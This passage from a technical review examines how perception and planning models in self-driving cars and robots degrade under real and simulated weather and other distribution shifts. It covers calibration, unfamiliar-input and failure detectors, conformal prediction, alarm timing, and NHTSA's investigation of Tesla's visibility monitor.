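A correlation between benchmark and real-world scores describes how models compare with one another, but even a perfect correlation doesn't determine how often they fail in real conditions. Suppose three models score 60, 50 and 40 in artificial snow. The correlation is exactly 1 whether they score 30, 25 and 20 in real snow or 90, 85 and 80. The benchmark identifies the best model in both cases, but someone deciding whether that model is safe to use in snow needs to know its score in real snow.

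Measured performance differs greatly between corrupted and real images. Faster R-CNN kept 33% of its clean score on the corrupted Cityscapes images, but on BDD100K's real images it kept 99% in rain, 85% in snow and 72% at night. The training data also differed, but the gap is far too large to treat the Cityscapes figure as a forecast. Results also vary between real test sets. The detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested lost 19 to 35% on ACDC's rain images, while Faster R-CNN lost less than 1% on BDD100K's, where many images labelled "rainy" show only a wet road.

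A failure rate also depends on how often each condition occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of robustness weights each corruption by its approximate frequency in the real world, but the mCE weights all 15 equally. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in clear air, 10% in moderate snow and 60% in heavy snow. A benchmark that averages the two levels of snow would give it a score of 35%, regardless of where it is used. The detector would miss about 2.1% of pedestrians overall in a city with moderate snow 1% of the time and heavy snow 0.1% of the time, and 6.5% in a city where those figures are 20% and 5%.

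The model in the vehicle may also differ from the one in the benchmark, because developers often compress a network so that it runs on a small computer, storing its numbers with less precision. Hasan and Peng found that compression to 8-bit numbers typically increased or decreased the harm from corruption by about 2 percentage points. On two of their four datasets, compression changed which model had the smallest error on corrupted images. Developers therefore have to run the benchmark on the compressed model.

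### What damaged frames leave out

Snow reduces tyre grip as well as visibility. On dry asphalt, with a friction coefficient of about 0.7, a car at 50 km/h needs roughly 14 metres to brake to a stop. On packed snow, with a coefficient of about 0.2, it needs 49 metres. If a detector finds a pedestrian 30 metres away, the car has enough room to brake on the asphalt but not on the snow, yet the detection gets the same score on a corruption benchmark in both cases.

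People also behave differently in bad weather. Drivers leave wider gaps and follow the tracks of the car ahead when snow hides the lane markings, and pedestrians walk in the road when the pavement is icy. Corrupted images miss these changes because they leave everyone where they were in the original clear-weather photograph, so a trajectory predictor can pass a test built from them without having learned anything about how people move in snow.

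Testing on single frames also doesn't show how long an error lasts. Suppose a detector misses a cyclist in 20% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is about one in ten million, and the detector will almost certainly find the cyclist in time. If the misses come from mud on the lens that hides the cyclist in every frame of one drive in five, the chance is 20%, even though the per-frame score is the same.

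Some benchmarks use sequences of frames instead of single images. Alongside ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-P, a set of short sequences in which the picture changes slightly from frame to frame. One of their networks changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when the picture was only growing or shrinking a little. *DRIVE-C* keeps each corruption in place for a whole clip, but the clips last four seconds, much less than a snowstorm. Zhuo and colleagues fed their module 50 damaged frames in a row, reusing each repaired view to predict the next. With LSS, its score in fog fell only from 28.4 to 27.9, so errors did not build up quickly. However, all of these tests are open-loop.

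Finally, a corruption function only alters what is already in the picture. It can put snowflakes in front of a parked car, but it doesn't add a snowplough, a fallen branch, a bank of cleared snow across the cycle lane or a flooded underpass. These come with the weather, and some are rare in the training data because that weather is rare there too. A model can therefore score nearly as well under artificial snow as on clean images without being tested on any of them.

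## Uncertainty estimates and detectors of unfamiliar input

A car driving through falling snow needs an estimate of how far to rely on its latest camera image, which a benchmark score can't provide because it is an average over many images. Suppose the perception module labels a dim shape beside the road at night as a cyclist. An engineer can ask how likely the label is to be wrong, how much the image differs from the training images, and which part of the road the cyclist will be in two seconds later. These questions need different methods, and their answers needn't agree, since an image can be very unlike the training data and still show an obvious cyclist.

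### How likely an answer is to be wrong

A classifier first computes a raw score z for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(z)ₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Developers usually treat the largest softmax output as the model's confidence. If the raw scores for cyclist, pedestrian and post are 4, 2 and 0, the confidence in "cyclist" is 87%, but softmax does not ensure that such answers are right 87% of the time. It also divides all the probability among the classes the model knows, so this model would label a cow on the road as a cyclist, a pedestrian or a post.

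Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins, weighting each bin s by its number of predictions nₛ:

ECE = Σₛ (nₛ/N) · |accuracyₛ − confidenceₛ|

Suppose a detector makes 100 predictions. In 60 of them its confidence averages 90%, and 48 of those (80%) are right. In the other 40 its confidence averages 60%, and 26 (65%) are right. Then

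ECE = 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.60| = 0.08.

The detector is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, and the ECE treats both errors alike, although overconfidence is usually more dangerous on a road. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a detector can also have an ECE of zero without showing which answers to distrust. In this example, it would do so by reporting 74% confidence, its overall accuracy, for every prediction. They therefore also report the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true answer, which penalises uninformative confidence as well as miscalibration.

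Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. It divides all the raw scores by one number, T, before applying softmax. The developer chooses the T that best fits labelled examples kept out of training. With T = 2, the confidence in "cyclist" drops from 87% to 67%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. If the examples used to choose T were all recorded in daylight, the correction may be wrong at night.

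Two other methods estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and which more data could reduce. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, runs the same image through the network many times and averages the answers. A deep ensemble averages the answers of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Networks trained on the same data should agree where the data determine the answer, and they may disagree elsewhere. An earlier example had two models that gave identical answers on every daylight image and opposite ones at night. Running both would expose the problem on the first night image. However, an ensemble can't expose a mistake that all its members share, and ten networks need about ten times the computing power of one.

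### From the 2019 test to larger models

Ovadia and colleagues were the first to compare these methods on a large scale under distribution shift. They trained classifiers on images, text and advertising data, then tested them on increasingly altered inputs. For the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 16 of Hendrycks and Dietterich's artificial corruptions at five severities. The table gives the ECE of a ResNet-50 on corrupted ImageNet images. The upper quartile is the ECE exceeded on a quarter of the 80 corrupted test sets.

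| Method | Median ECE | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the corruption got stronger. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images and mild corruptions but did worse than other methods on strong ones. Ensembles degraded least, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Extra capacity didn't explain the ensembles' advantage, since networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than ordinary ones.

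Ensembles did not lead on every dataset. On the advertising data, their median ECE was 0.100, about the same as plain softmax at 0.097, while temperature scaling had a median of 0.113. Dropout was well calibrated on ImageNet, but its Brier score was slightly worse than that of plain softmax. When classifiers of handwritten digits were given letters instead, most methods still made confident predictions.

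*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image networks with three older ones and found that the recent ones were underconfident on ordinary photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of ImageNet images but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. On corrupted images, the recent networks' ECE fell as the corruption became more severe.

Corruption lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence, so an underconfident model's calibration error can fall as the two move closer together. Suppose a model is 80% confident and 90% accurate in clear air, then 76% confident and 78% accurate in fog. Its ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.02, even though its error rate rises from 10% to 22%.

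Correcting the underconfidence removes this accidental margin. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on clean images to 0.016. For EVA, another of the recent networks, it raised the error at the two highest severities by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with no correction. A developer who tunes confidence estimates on clear-weather images could therefore make them less reliable in a storm.

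Results are somewhat better under real shifts. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested them on changes such as a different hospital scanner or a new location for wildlife cameras. Models that started from a large pretrained encoder were much better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and a check on model size showed that this was due to the pretraining. Ensembles of three models also improved calibration. The best results came from correcting the confidence of each pretrained model before averaging the models' predictions.

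In the same study, adding unrelated texture images to the examples used to set the temperature improved a single model's calibration under shift, even for medical scans. It often worsened calibration on familiar data and, for ensembles, it often worsened calibration under shift too.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 frozen encoders, each with a small trained classifier added, on satellite images with simulated cloud and other disturbances. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles offset the loss of calibration. A method based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the expected calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15% and the models remained overconfident, so withholding low-confidence answers did not filter out the errors.

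Ensembles may have helped in only one of the two studies because Roschewitz and colleagues combined whole networks, whereas Lehmann and colleagues never changed the encoder, so all members of an ensemble worked from the same features. If cloud removes the relevant feature, that feature cannot make the members' predictions differ. Frozen encoders made driving policies much more robust in the tests described earlier. An ensemble that saves compute by sharing a frozen encoder may have the same weakness, although nobody has shown this in a car.

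*Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to choose the calibration temperature T to suit the conditions. The method corrupts labelled images at several strengths and fits a separate T at each. When unlabelled images arrive from new conditions, it uses the T from the corrupted set whose average confidence is closest to theirs. This requires a batch of the new images and assumes that two sets with the same average confidence have similar accuracy. The assumption held well enough in the paper's tests, but it would fail for a model that stays fully confident in fog.

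### How unfamiliar an input is

A detector of unfamiliar input gives each input a score, and a high score means that the input is unlike the training data. There are several ways to compute this score.

A reconstruction detector uses a network trained on familiar images to compress an image and rebuild it. The more the copy differs from the original, the higher the image's unfamiliarity score. A plain grey wall is easy to rebuild even if the training data contained no walls, so the score can reflect how complicated an image is rather than how unfamiliar it is.

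A distance detector works on the features that a network extracts from the image. The Mahalanobis distance compares the features z with the training average μ and allows for how much the training features vary, through their covariance matrix Σ:

d(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Suppose one feature tracks brightness and has a standard deviation of 3 in the training data, while another tracks the slope of the road and has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two are uncorrelated, an image 3 units from the average in brightness is at distance 1, which is ordinary, but an image 3 units from the average in slope is at distance 6.

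Gradient detectors measure how strongly the network's weights would have to change to fit an input. Training has already reduced that change for familiar inputs, so a large gradient suggests an unfamiliar one.

Researchers usually judge detectors by AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

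A benchmark presented at a software-testing conference in April 2026 compared nine detectors on simulated and real driving images. The unfamiliar images were made with three artificial weather effects and four adversarial attacks. Distance detectors did best overall and were the most consistent, closely followed by detectors that estimate how probable an image's features are. Reconstruction detectors and those built on generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, varied much more from test to test. As with any corruption benchmark, the ranking may not hold in real weather, because the weather effects were artificial.

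Detecting unfamiliar traffic is harder. The uncertainty scores that Malinin and colleagues tested on trajectory prediction hardly distinguished new cities from Moscow. *Forecasting the Past* improves on this with a detector based on gradients. Computing the gradient requires a prediction error, but a car can't measure the error of a forecast until it has seen what road users actually do. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis therefore split each road user's recorded track in two. A small added network predicts the second half from the first, and the gradient of its error gives the score.

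On Malinin and colleagues' data, this detector reached an AUROC of 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method. The size of the prediction error alone gave only 51%, so nearly all the information came from the gradient. The detector still gives a familiar scene a higher score than an unfamiliar one 29% of the time.

A second test casts doubt on the score itself. The researchers removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from another dataset, Argoverse, and used the missing manoeuvres as unfamiliar input. The AUROC was between 70% and 79%, but unfamiliar tracks often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, which the researchers attribute to unstable training after so much data was removed. If unfamiliar traffic can produce either larger or smaller gradients, a developer needs examples of it, which they lack, to know which scores to worry about.

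### Objects that don't belong on the road

Detectors can also score each pixel to find objects from classes the segmentation model never learned. Most tests of this use a few photo datasets. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (July 2026) still uses three established ones, Fishyscapes, SegmentMeIfYouCan and RoadAnomaly. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) also lists a newer dataset for 3D scenes, Spotting the Unexpected.

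Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) extended the test to video in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, comparing 11 existing methods with two of their own. The table gives five results on Lost&Found, a set of German road scenes. The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary pixels flagged when the method finds 95% of obstacle pixels. The last column gives the F1 score for whole objects, which combines precision and recall. All figures are percentages.

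| Method | AUROC | Average precision | False alarm rate | F1 for objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.0 | 7.3 | 56.1 | 35.6 |
| Largest raw score | 90.5 | 10.4 | 36.1 | 44.3 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 93.0 | 15.0 | 22.8 | 41.3 |
| M2F-Video | 95.1 | 60.5 | 27.3 | 37.3 |
| CC-SAM2 (the team's own) | 98.4 | 57.8 | 6.2 | 14.7 |

AUROC does not account for how rare obstacles are, so most flagged pixels can be false alarms even when it is 89%. Random scores have an average precision of 0.73% here, which implies that obstacles cover about 0.7% of the pixels. When softmax confidence catches 95% of obstacle pixels, only about one in 80 flagged pixels belongs to an obstacle. CC-SAM2 improves this to about one in ten.

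CC-SAM2 also has by far the lowest score for whole objects. A planner has to steer around whole objects, so the method with the best AUROC may not be the most useful one. Whether an object counts as unfamiliar in these tests depends on the model's list of classes. In the large Chinese dataset that Rai and colleagues assembled, the "obstacles" include traffic cones, dustbins and tricycles, which are not rare on streets.

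### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An unfamiliar input is often harmless. A robot that has learned to pick up white mugs may pick up a bright orange one without trouble, and an alarm would stop it needlessly. Some unfamiliar conditions make the task easier. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) describes a trajectory predictor whose error limits, set in slow traffic, were too wide for fast traffic, where cars mostly drive straight.

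Models can also fail on input that looks familiar. The driving models that Gao and colleagues tested failed ordinary turns, and their first bad plan usually came while the car was still within half a metre of the human driver's path. A detector would probably not have flagged the view from there. Features can also change little while losing information that the task needs. In Lehmann and colleagues' tests, cloud changed the features of encoders trained on satellite images less than those of general image encoders, yet both kinds lost about the same amount of task information. A distance detector using a satellite encoder's features might therefore miss images on which the encoder fails.

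### Failure detectors for robots

A robot's confidence poorly predicts whether it will finish a task. According to *CalVLA* (2026), a vision-language-action model (VLA) can keep outputting actions with high confidence after its gripper has missed the object. Imitation training teaches the model which action a person would take, but not whether the task will succeed.

Zollo and Zemel's *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) was the first study of this kind of calibration. It proposes averaging confidence over several wordings of the same instruction and correcting it separately for each part of the action. CalVLA instead retrains the policy on the outcomes of its attempts, so that failed attempts get lower confidence than successful ones. *VLAConf* (2026) leaves the policy unchanged and estimates the probability of success from the policy's internal features, using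 only successful demonstrations.

Failure detectors also learn from failed runs. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on a VLA's internal features from runs labelled as successes or failures. It builds on the observation that features from failing runs drift into the same region, even when the tasks differ. One version of the detector adds a score at each time step to a running total and flags a failure when the total is high.

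The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, for distinguishing failed from successful runs in simulation. "New tasks" are tasks absent from the detector's training data.

| Score | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely action token | 55.8 | 61.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3 | 67.5 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours (cosine) | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| SAFE | 81.4 | 78.0 |

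The results in the first row, which cover only two of the four combinations of model and benchmark, are not far above chance. The distances measure whether a run looks more like earlier successes or earlier failures. They work well on familiar tasks but much less well on new ones, because a new task looks different from the recorded successes even when the robot performs it correctly. SAFE loses only about three points on new tasks, though the Mahalanobis distance was slightly better there in two of the four combinations.

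Other detectors watch the robot's behaviour. Sentinel, described in the thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks whether successive plans agree and uses a vision-language model to compare the scene with a description of the task. It detected over 97% of unknown failures in its tests. When *SAFE* tested the consistency check alone, with 10 sampled plans instead of the original 256, it did much worse, averaging 65% AUROC on new tasks. One plausible reason is that a robot that steadily moves the wrong object still has consistent plans.

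*RAFAIL* (2026) tracks only the relationships that matter to the task, such as the position of the gripper relative to a cup. On three real tasks, it reached a balanced accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 65.2% for the best alternative. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged as failures, so guessing would give 50%.

Distribution shift can also degrade these detectors. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE with clutter, changed lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. On a real robot arm running π0, SAFE's F1 score averaged 0.41 over a range of thresholds. Flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73, since more than half the runs failed. Adding altered scenes and instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data raised its score to 0.54, still below the score for flagging every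 run. With another policy, π0-FAST, the same change raised SAFE's score from 0.75 to 0.81, above the 0.77 for flagging every run.

The comparison is a little harsh, because F1 doesn't count the successful runs that a detector correctly leaves unflagged, and a detector that always raises the alarm is useless. The π0 detector was also trained on only 76 runs. Even so, a detector's success on new tasks in a familiar laboratory evidently doesn't guarantee that it will work under clutter and new lighting.

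### A range that contains the truth

Conformal prediction turns a model's predictions into ranges with a guaranteed success rate. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works with any model. To predict where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, a developer would:

1. Set aside n recorded scenes that the model did not train on.
2. Measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions in each.
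3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable share of misses. Call it r.
4. Draw a circle of radius r around each new prediction.

The circle C(X) then contains the true position Y with probability

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

For example, with 99 recorded scenes and α = 0.1, r is the 90th smallest error. If the new scene is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the circles will then be large.

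This relies on exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the recorded and new scenes would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. A distribution shift between the recorded and new scenes generally breaks this condition.

Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average, so coverage can be 95% for pedestrians on the pavement and 60% for those stepping into the road. It is also an average over the calibration sets a developer might collect, so any one set can give lower coverage. To be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage, a developer needs 29 or more calibration scenes, because the chance that all 29 errors fall below the true 90% point is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%.

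### Coverage at night

Suppose a developer calibrates by day, when 90% of errors are below 1.2 metres and 68% are below 0.6 metres, and so draws circles labelled "90%" with a radius of 1.2 metres. If darkness doubles every error, these circles contain the pedestrian only 68% of the time at night, because only errors that would have been below 0.6 metres by day stay below 1.2 metres. The radius would have to be 2.4 metres to contain the pedestrian 90% of the time at night. If 30% of driving takes place at night, overall coverage with the original radius is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 68%, or about 83%.

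A shift can also make coverage too high. The predictor in *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes* was calibrated on slow traffic and covered 99.8% of fast traffic. The paper concludes that its coverage holds when speed changes, but this depends on the direction of the change. Fast traffic was easier to predict, so calibrating on it and testing on slow traffic would probably have given too little coverage. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that coverage falls when deployment contains more hard cases than the calibration data, and rises when it contains fewer.

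A second test of the same predictor suggests a practical remedy, which is to calibrate on data from the place of use, even if the training data come from somewhere else. The researchers trained the predictor on four pedestrian scenes, calibrated it on half the data from a fifth and tested it on the other half. Average coverage was 90.9%, against a target of 90%.

Robot failure detectors that use conformal prediction to set their alarm thresholds have the same problem. SAFE's threshold is meant to limit how often a successful run sets off an alarm, but it is calibrated on familiar tasks, and the guarantee does not extend to new ones. *Foresight* (2026), which presents a detector based on a model that predicts future video features, acknowledges the same limit. Rajaprakash and colleagues' altered scenes bring the calibration data closer to deployment conditions but do not restore the guarantee.

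### Adjusting for a known or unknown shift

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for covariate shift by giving each calibration error a weight

w(x) = q(x)/p(x),

the ratio of how common that input is in deployment to how common it is in the calibration data. The radius then comes from the weighted errors. If 5% of 1,000 calibration scenes are from the night and half of all driving will be, each night scene gets a weight of 10 and each day scene about 0.53.

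The developer has to know these ratios or estimate them from unlabelled images of the new conditions. Large weights also reduce the effective sample size. By the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 scenes in this example are equivalent to about 190 equally weighted scenes. If the calibration data contain no night scenes, the ratio for night scenes is infinite and the method fails, even though this is the case where it is most needed.

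Other versions replace the exact ratio with a limit on the shift. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) guarantees coverage, up to a small error, for every shift whose ratio belongs to a class the developer chose beforehand. These shifts can change the answers as well as the inputs.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) considers shifts in the errors themselves. If no error can grow by more than η, adding η to the radius preserves the guarantee. This can make the radius much larger than necessary. If the largest daytime error is 3 metres and darkness doubles every error, η must be 3 metres, which raises the radius from 1.2 to 4.2 metres, although 2.4 would be enough. The method can also allow a fraction ρ of cases to change in any way, by calibrating for a coverage of 1 − α + ρ. For 90% coverage, ρ has to stay below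 10%, because otherwise no finite radius is safe.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, needs no such limit in advance. It adjusts the working miss rate αₜ after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the range missed the truth and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.009 and so widens the next range, while each success raises it by 0.001. The two balance when one prediction in ten misses.

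The long-run average is correct even if the distribution keeps changing, but the method needs to learn the true answer soon after each prediction. This is easy for a pedestrian's position, because the car can usually observe it two seconds later. The correction still lags behind the shift. A car that drives from daylight into a dark tunnel starts with circles sized for daylight and widens them only as misses accumulate. If the car labels a dim shape at the roadside "cyclist", there may be no correction at all, because the car can drive past without learning what the shape was.

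## From a warning to a safe action

A detector that correctly flags thick fog hasn't yet made anyone safer. The alarm has to come early enough, the machine or its driver has to choose a suitable fallback, and the fallback must not cause a crash of its own. Once an unfamiliar condition has arisen, the chance that the whole chain works is

P(chain works) = P(detected) × P(alarm in time) × P(suitable fallback) × P(fallback safe),

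where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If each is 90%, the chain works 66% of the time. A perfect detector would raise that only to 73%, because the other three steps would still fail as often as before. (A car can also get through fog without any alarm, so this isn't its overall chance of avoiding a crash.)

### How many alarms are right

Suppose one minute of driving in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector raises an alarm in 95% of unfamiliar minutes and 5% of familiar ones. Over 1,000 minutes, it will raise 0.95 correct alarms on average and 999 × 0.05, or about 50, false ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

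0.95 / (0.95 + 49.95) ≈ 1.9%.

The driver would hear an alarm about every 20 minutes, nearly always a false one, and would probably learn to ignore the alarms. The table shows the effect of reducing the false alarm rate while the hit rate stays at 95%.

| False alarm rate | Average time between alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 minutes | 1.9% |
| 1% | 1.5 hours | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 8.6 hours | 49% |

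A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the detector's threshold, but this also lowers the hit rate. The developer can also have the system wait for two alarms in a row. If errors in successive checks were independent, this would cut the false alarm rate to 0.25% and the hit rate to about 90%, and 27% of alarms would be correct. But a low sun that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next one too, and the car keeps moving while the system waits.

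Even when an alarm correctly detects unfamiliar input, that input is often harmless. If one unfamiliar minute in ten would lead to a serious error, about 0.2% of the alarms in the original example would come before such an error.

### How early an alarm must come

At 40 mph, a car travels 17.9 metres a second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond to an alarm covers 27 metres before braking. Braking at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, takes another 23 metres:

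17.9 × 1.5 + 17.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 50 metres.

If the alarm sounds when a stationary car is 30 metres ahead, the driver has about 3 metres left for braking and hits it at 37 mph. A system that brakes automatically and at once would stop 7 metres short of the car. At 70 mph the driver would need 117 metres to stop, and someone who has to look up from a phone and work out what is wrong may take much longer than 1.5 seconds to react.

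Automatic braking saves the driver's response time, but it also acts on false alarms that a driver could have dismissed with a glance. If the system braked hard at a false alarm every 20 minutes, it would endanger the cars behind. A system can therefore use different thresholds for different responses, for example easing off the accelerator on weak evidence and braking hard only on strong evidence.

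### Experiments that connect uncertainty to control

Researchers usually score uncertainty estimates on recorded images, without testing whether the estimates improve a machine's decisions. Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, tested this in the CARLA simulator. Their agent learned by trial and error to drive 150 metres along a straight road. It could accelerate and brake but not steer, and the cars ahead braked periodically. The reward favoured speed and penalised collisions and taking too long, so the agent couldn't simply wait for the road to clear.

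The agent perceived the road as a coarse overhead map. The researchers sometimes deleted the nearest car ahead, both cars ahead, the car behind, or every other car in its lane from this map. An agent trained with these deletions but not told when they happened drove defensively. It couldn't tell an empty lane from one with a missing car, so it always had reason to be careful. Another agent, which also received a code for the current type of deletion, adapted its driving to the situation and generally finished faster while still allowing for the risk.

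This suggests that uncertainty estimates can make a car less cautious when its perception is working, as well as more cautious when it isn't. However, the code was always right and identified exactly which cars were missing, whereas a real detector outputs an imperfect score and can't identify a car that the perception module has missed. The agent had also practised with all four kinds of deletion, so none was unfamiliar. The experiment measures how much perfect information helps on a simple task, and a real estimate would help less.

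*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a more realistic test. Its monitor, RiskMonitor, is a small network that runs beside an end-to-end planner without changing it. RiskMonitor estimates whether the planner's chosen path will lead to a collision, using the planner's internal features for that path and for the movements of other road users. A second version also uses the distances and angles between the planned path and each road user's predicted path. Both versions learn from examples labelled by whether the plan would have hit something, so they detect dangerous plans rather than unfamiliar images.

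The team connected the monitor to a simple rule that brakes the car to a stop when the estimated risk is high. They tested it in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that re-creates camera images from real recordings and stages dangerous encounters with stationary, crossing and oncoming vehicles. UniAD, one of the planners that did poorly on ordinary turns in Gao and colleagues' tests, collided in 63.9% of runs without the monitor, 26.5% with the basic monitor and 23.7% with the version that uses the predicted paths.

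That is a large gain for a small addition, but dangerous situations are far more common in NeuroNCAP than in ordinary driving. Just over half of the NeuroNCAP samples used to score the monitor led to a collision. At a threshold that caught half of the collisions, 95% of alarms were correct, which implies false alarms on about 2.7% of the harmless samples. If only one plan in 1,000 were dangerous, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make about 2% of alarms correct, and the car would often brake unnecessarily. On ordinary recorded driving from the nuScenes dataset, with four different planners, between 46.5% and 63.1% of alarms were correct at a threshold that again caught half of the collisions. If the car had stopped at every alarm, roughly half of its stops would have been unnecessary, and the monitor would still have missed half of the collisions.

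A simpler monitor would brake if the planned path overlapped any of the predicted paths. Xiong and colleagues found that such a rule was precise when it detected an overlap, but couldn't rank by risk the many plans with no overlap, because the planner's predictions were too often wrong. Systems that keep a safe stopping path ready and switch to it when the main plan fails a check have the same weakness, since the check also depends on predictions.

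Either kind of monitor might have prevented some of the failures in *Fail2Drive*, where models planned to drive into obstacles whose positions they already had. A monitor that uses only the planner's features and predictions is likely to help less when perception has missed the obstacle, because those inputs may contain no trace of it. An independent sensor or a separate check on the camera image could detect some of the obstacles that perception misses.

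### Tesla's warnings about poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but relies on a human driver to supervise and take over when necessary. In mid-2021, Tesla began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced a monitor, which it calls the degradation detection system, to alert the driver when the cameras can't see well enough.

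NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and six more recent incidents that may be related.

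In the crashes the agency reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The first two steps of the chain therefore failed, and the driver had little or no time for the rest. For example, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond cannot act on an alert that comes one second before impact.

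Tesla began to develop an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. According to NHTSA's summary of Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. That suggests it would not have affected the other six, and an earlier alert might not have prevented the three. In March 2026, the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency is concerned about both the original monitor and the updated one.

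Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of performance from glare. If this means that the network receives raw sensor values instead of a processed picture, it could preserve detail that ordinary processing throws away, but it couldn't restore detail in saturated pixels.

In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, the agency asks for the test results behind this capability. It also asks Tesla for the time between each of these steps:

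- an obscured view first appearing and the system recognising it
- recognition and the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- detection and the alert to the driver
- the alert and disengagement

These intervals would show how the warning time is used. The agency also wants to know why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but a driver who is looking away may miss a real warning. The agency raises the same trade-off for braking when it asks in the letter whether updates that reduced false braking in poor visibility also changed how often the system missed real problems.

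The documents don't show that distribution shift caused these crashes. NHTSA describes the conditions as common, so Tesla's training data may contain many examples of glare, and the cameras may not have captured the information the system needed. It has asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were used to train and test two versions of the monitor. The answers could show whether the monitor's own training data had too few examples of these conditions.

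We also can't calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes, because these documents don't include the number of miles FSD drove in similar conditions. The count may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August NHTSA gave it more time for some of them (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026), so the investigation was still open then. An engineering analysis can be the basis for a recall, as the trade publication TTNews noted when NHTSA upgraded the case.

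### Waymo's cars on flooded roads

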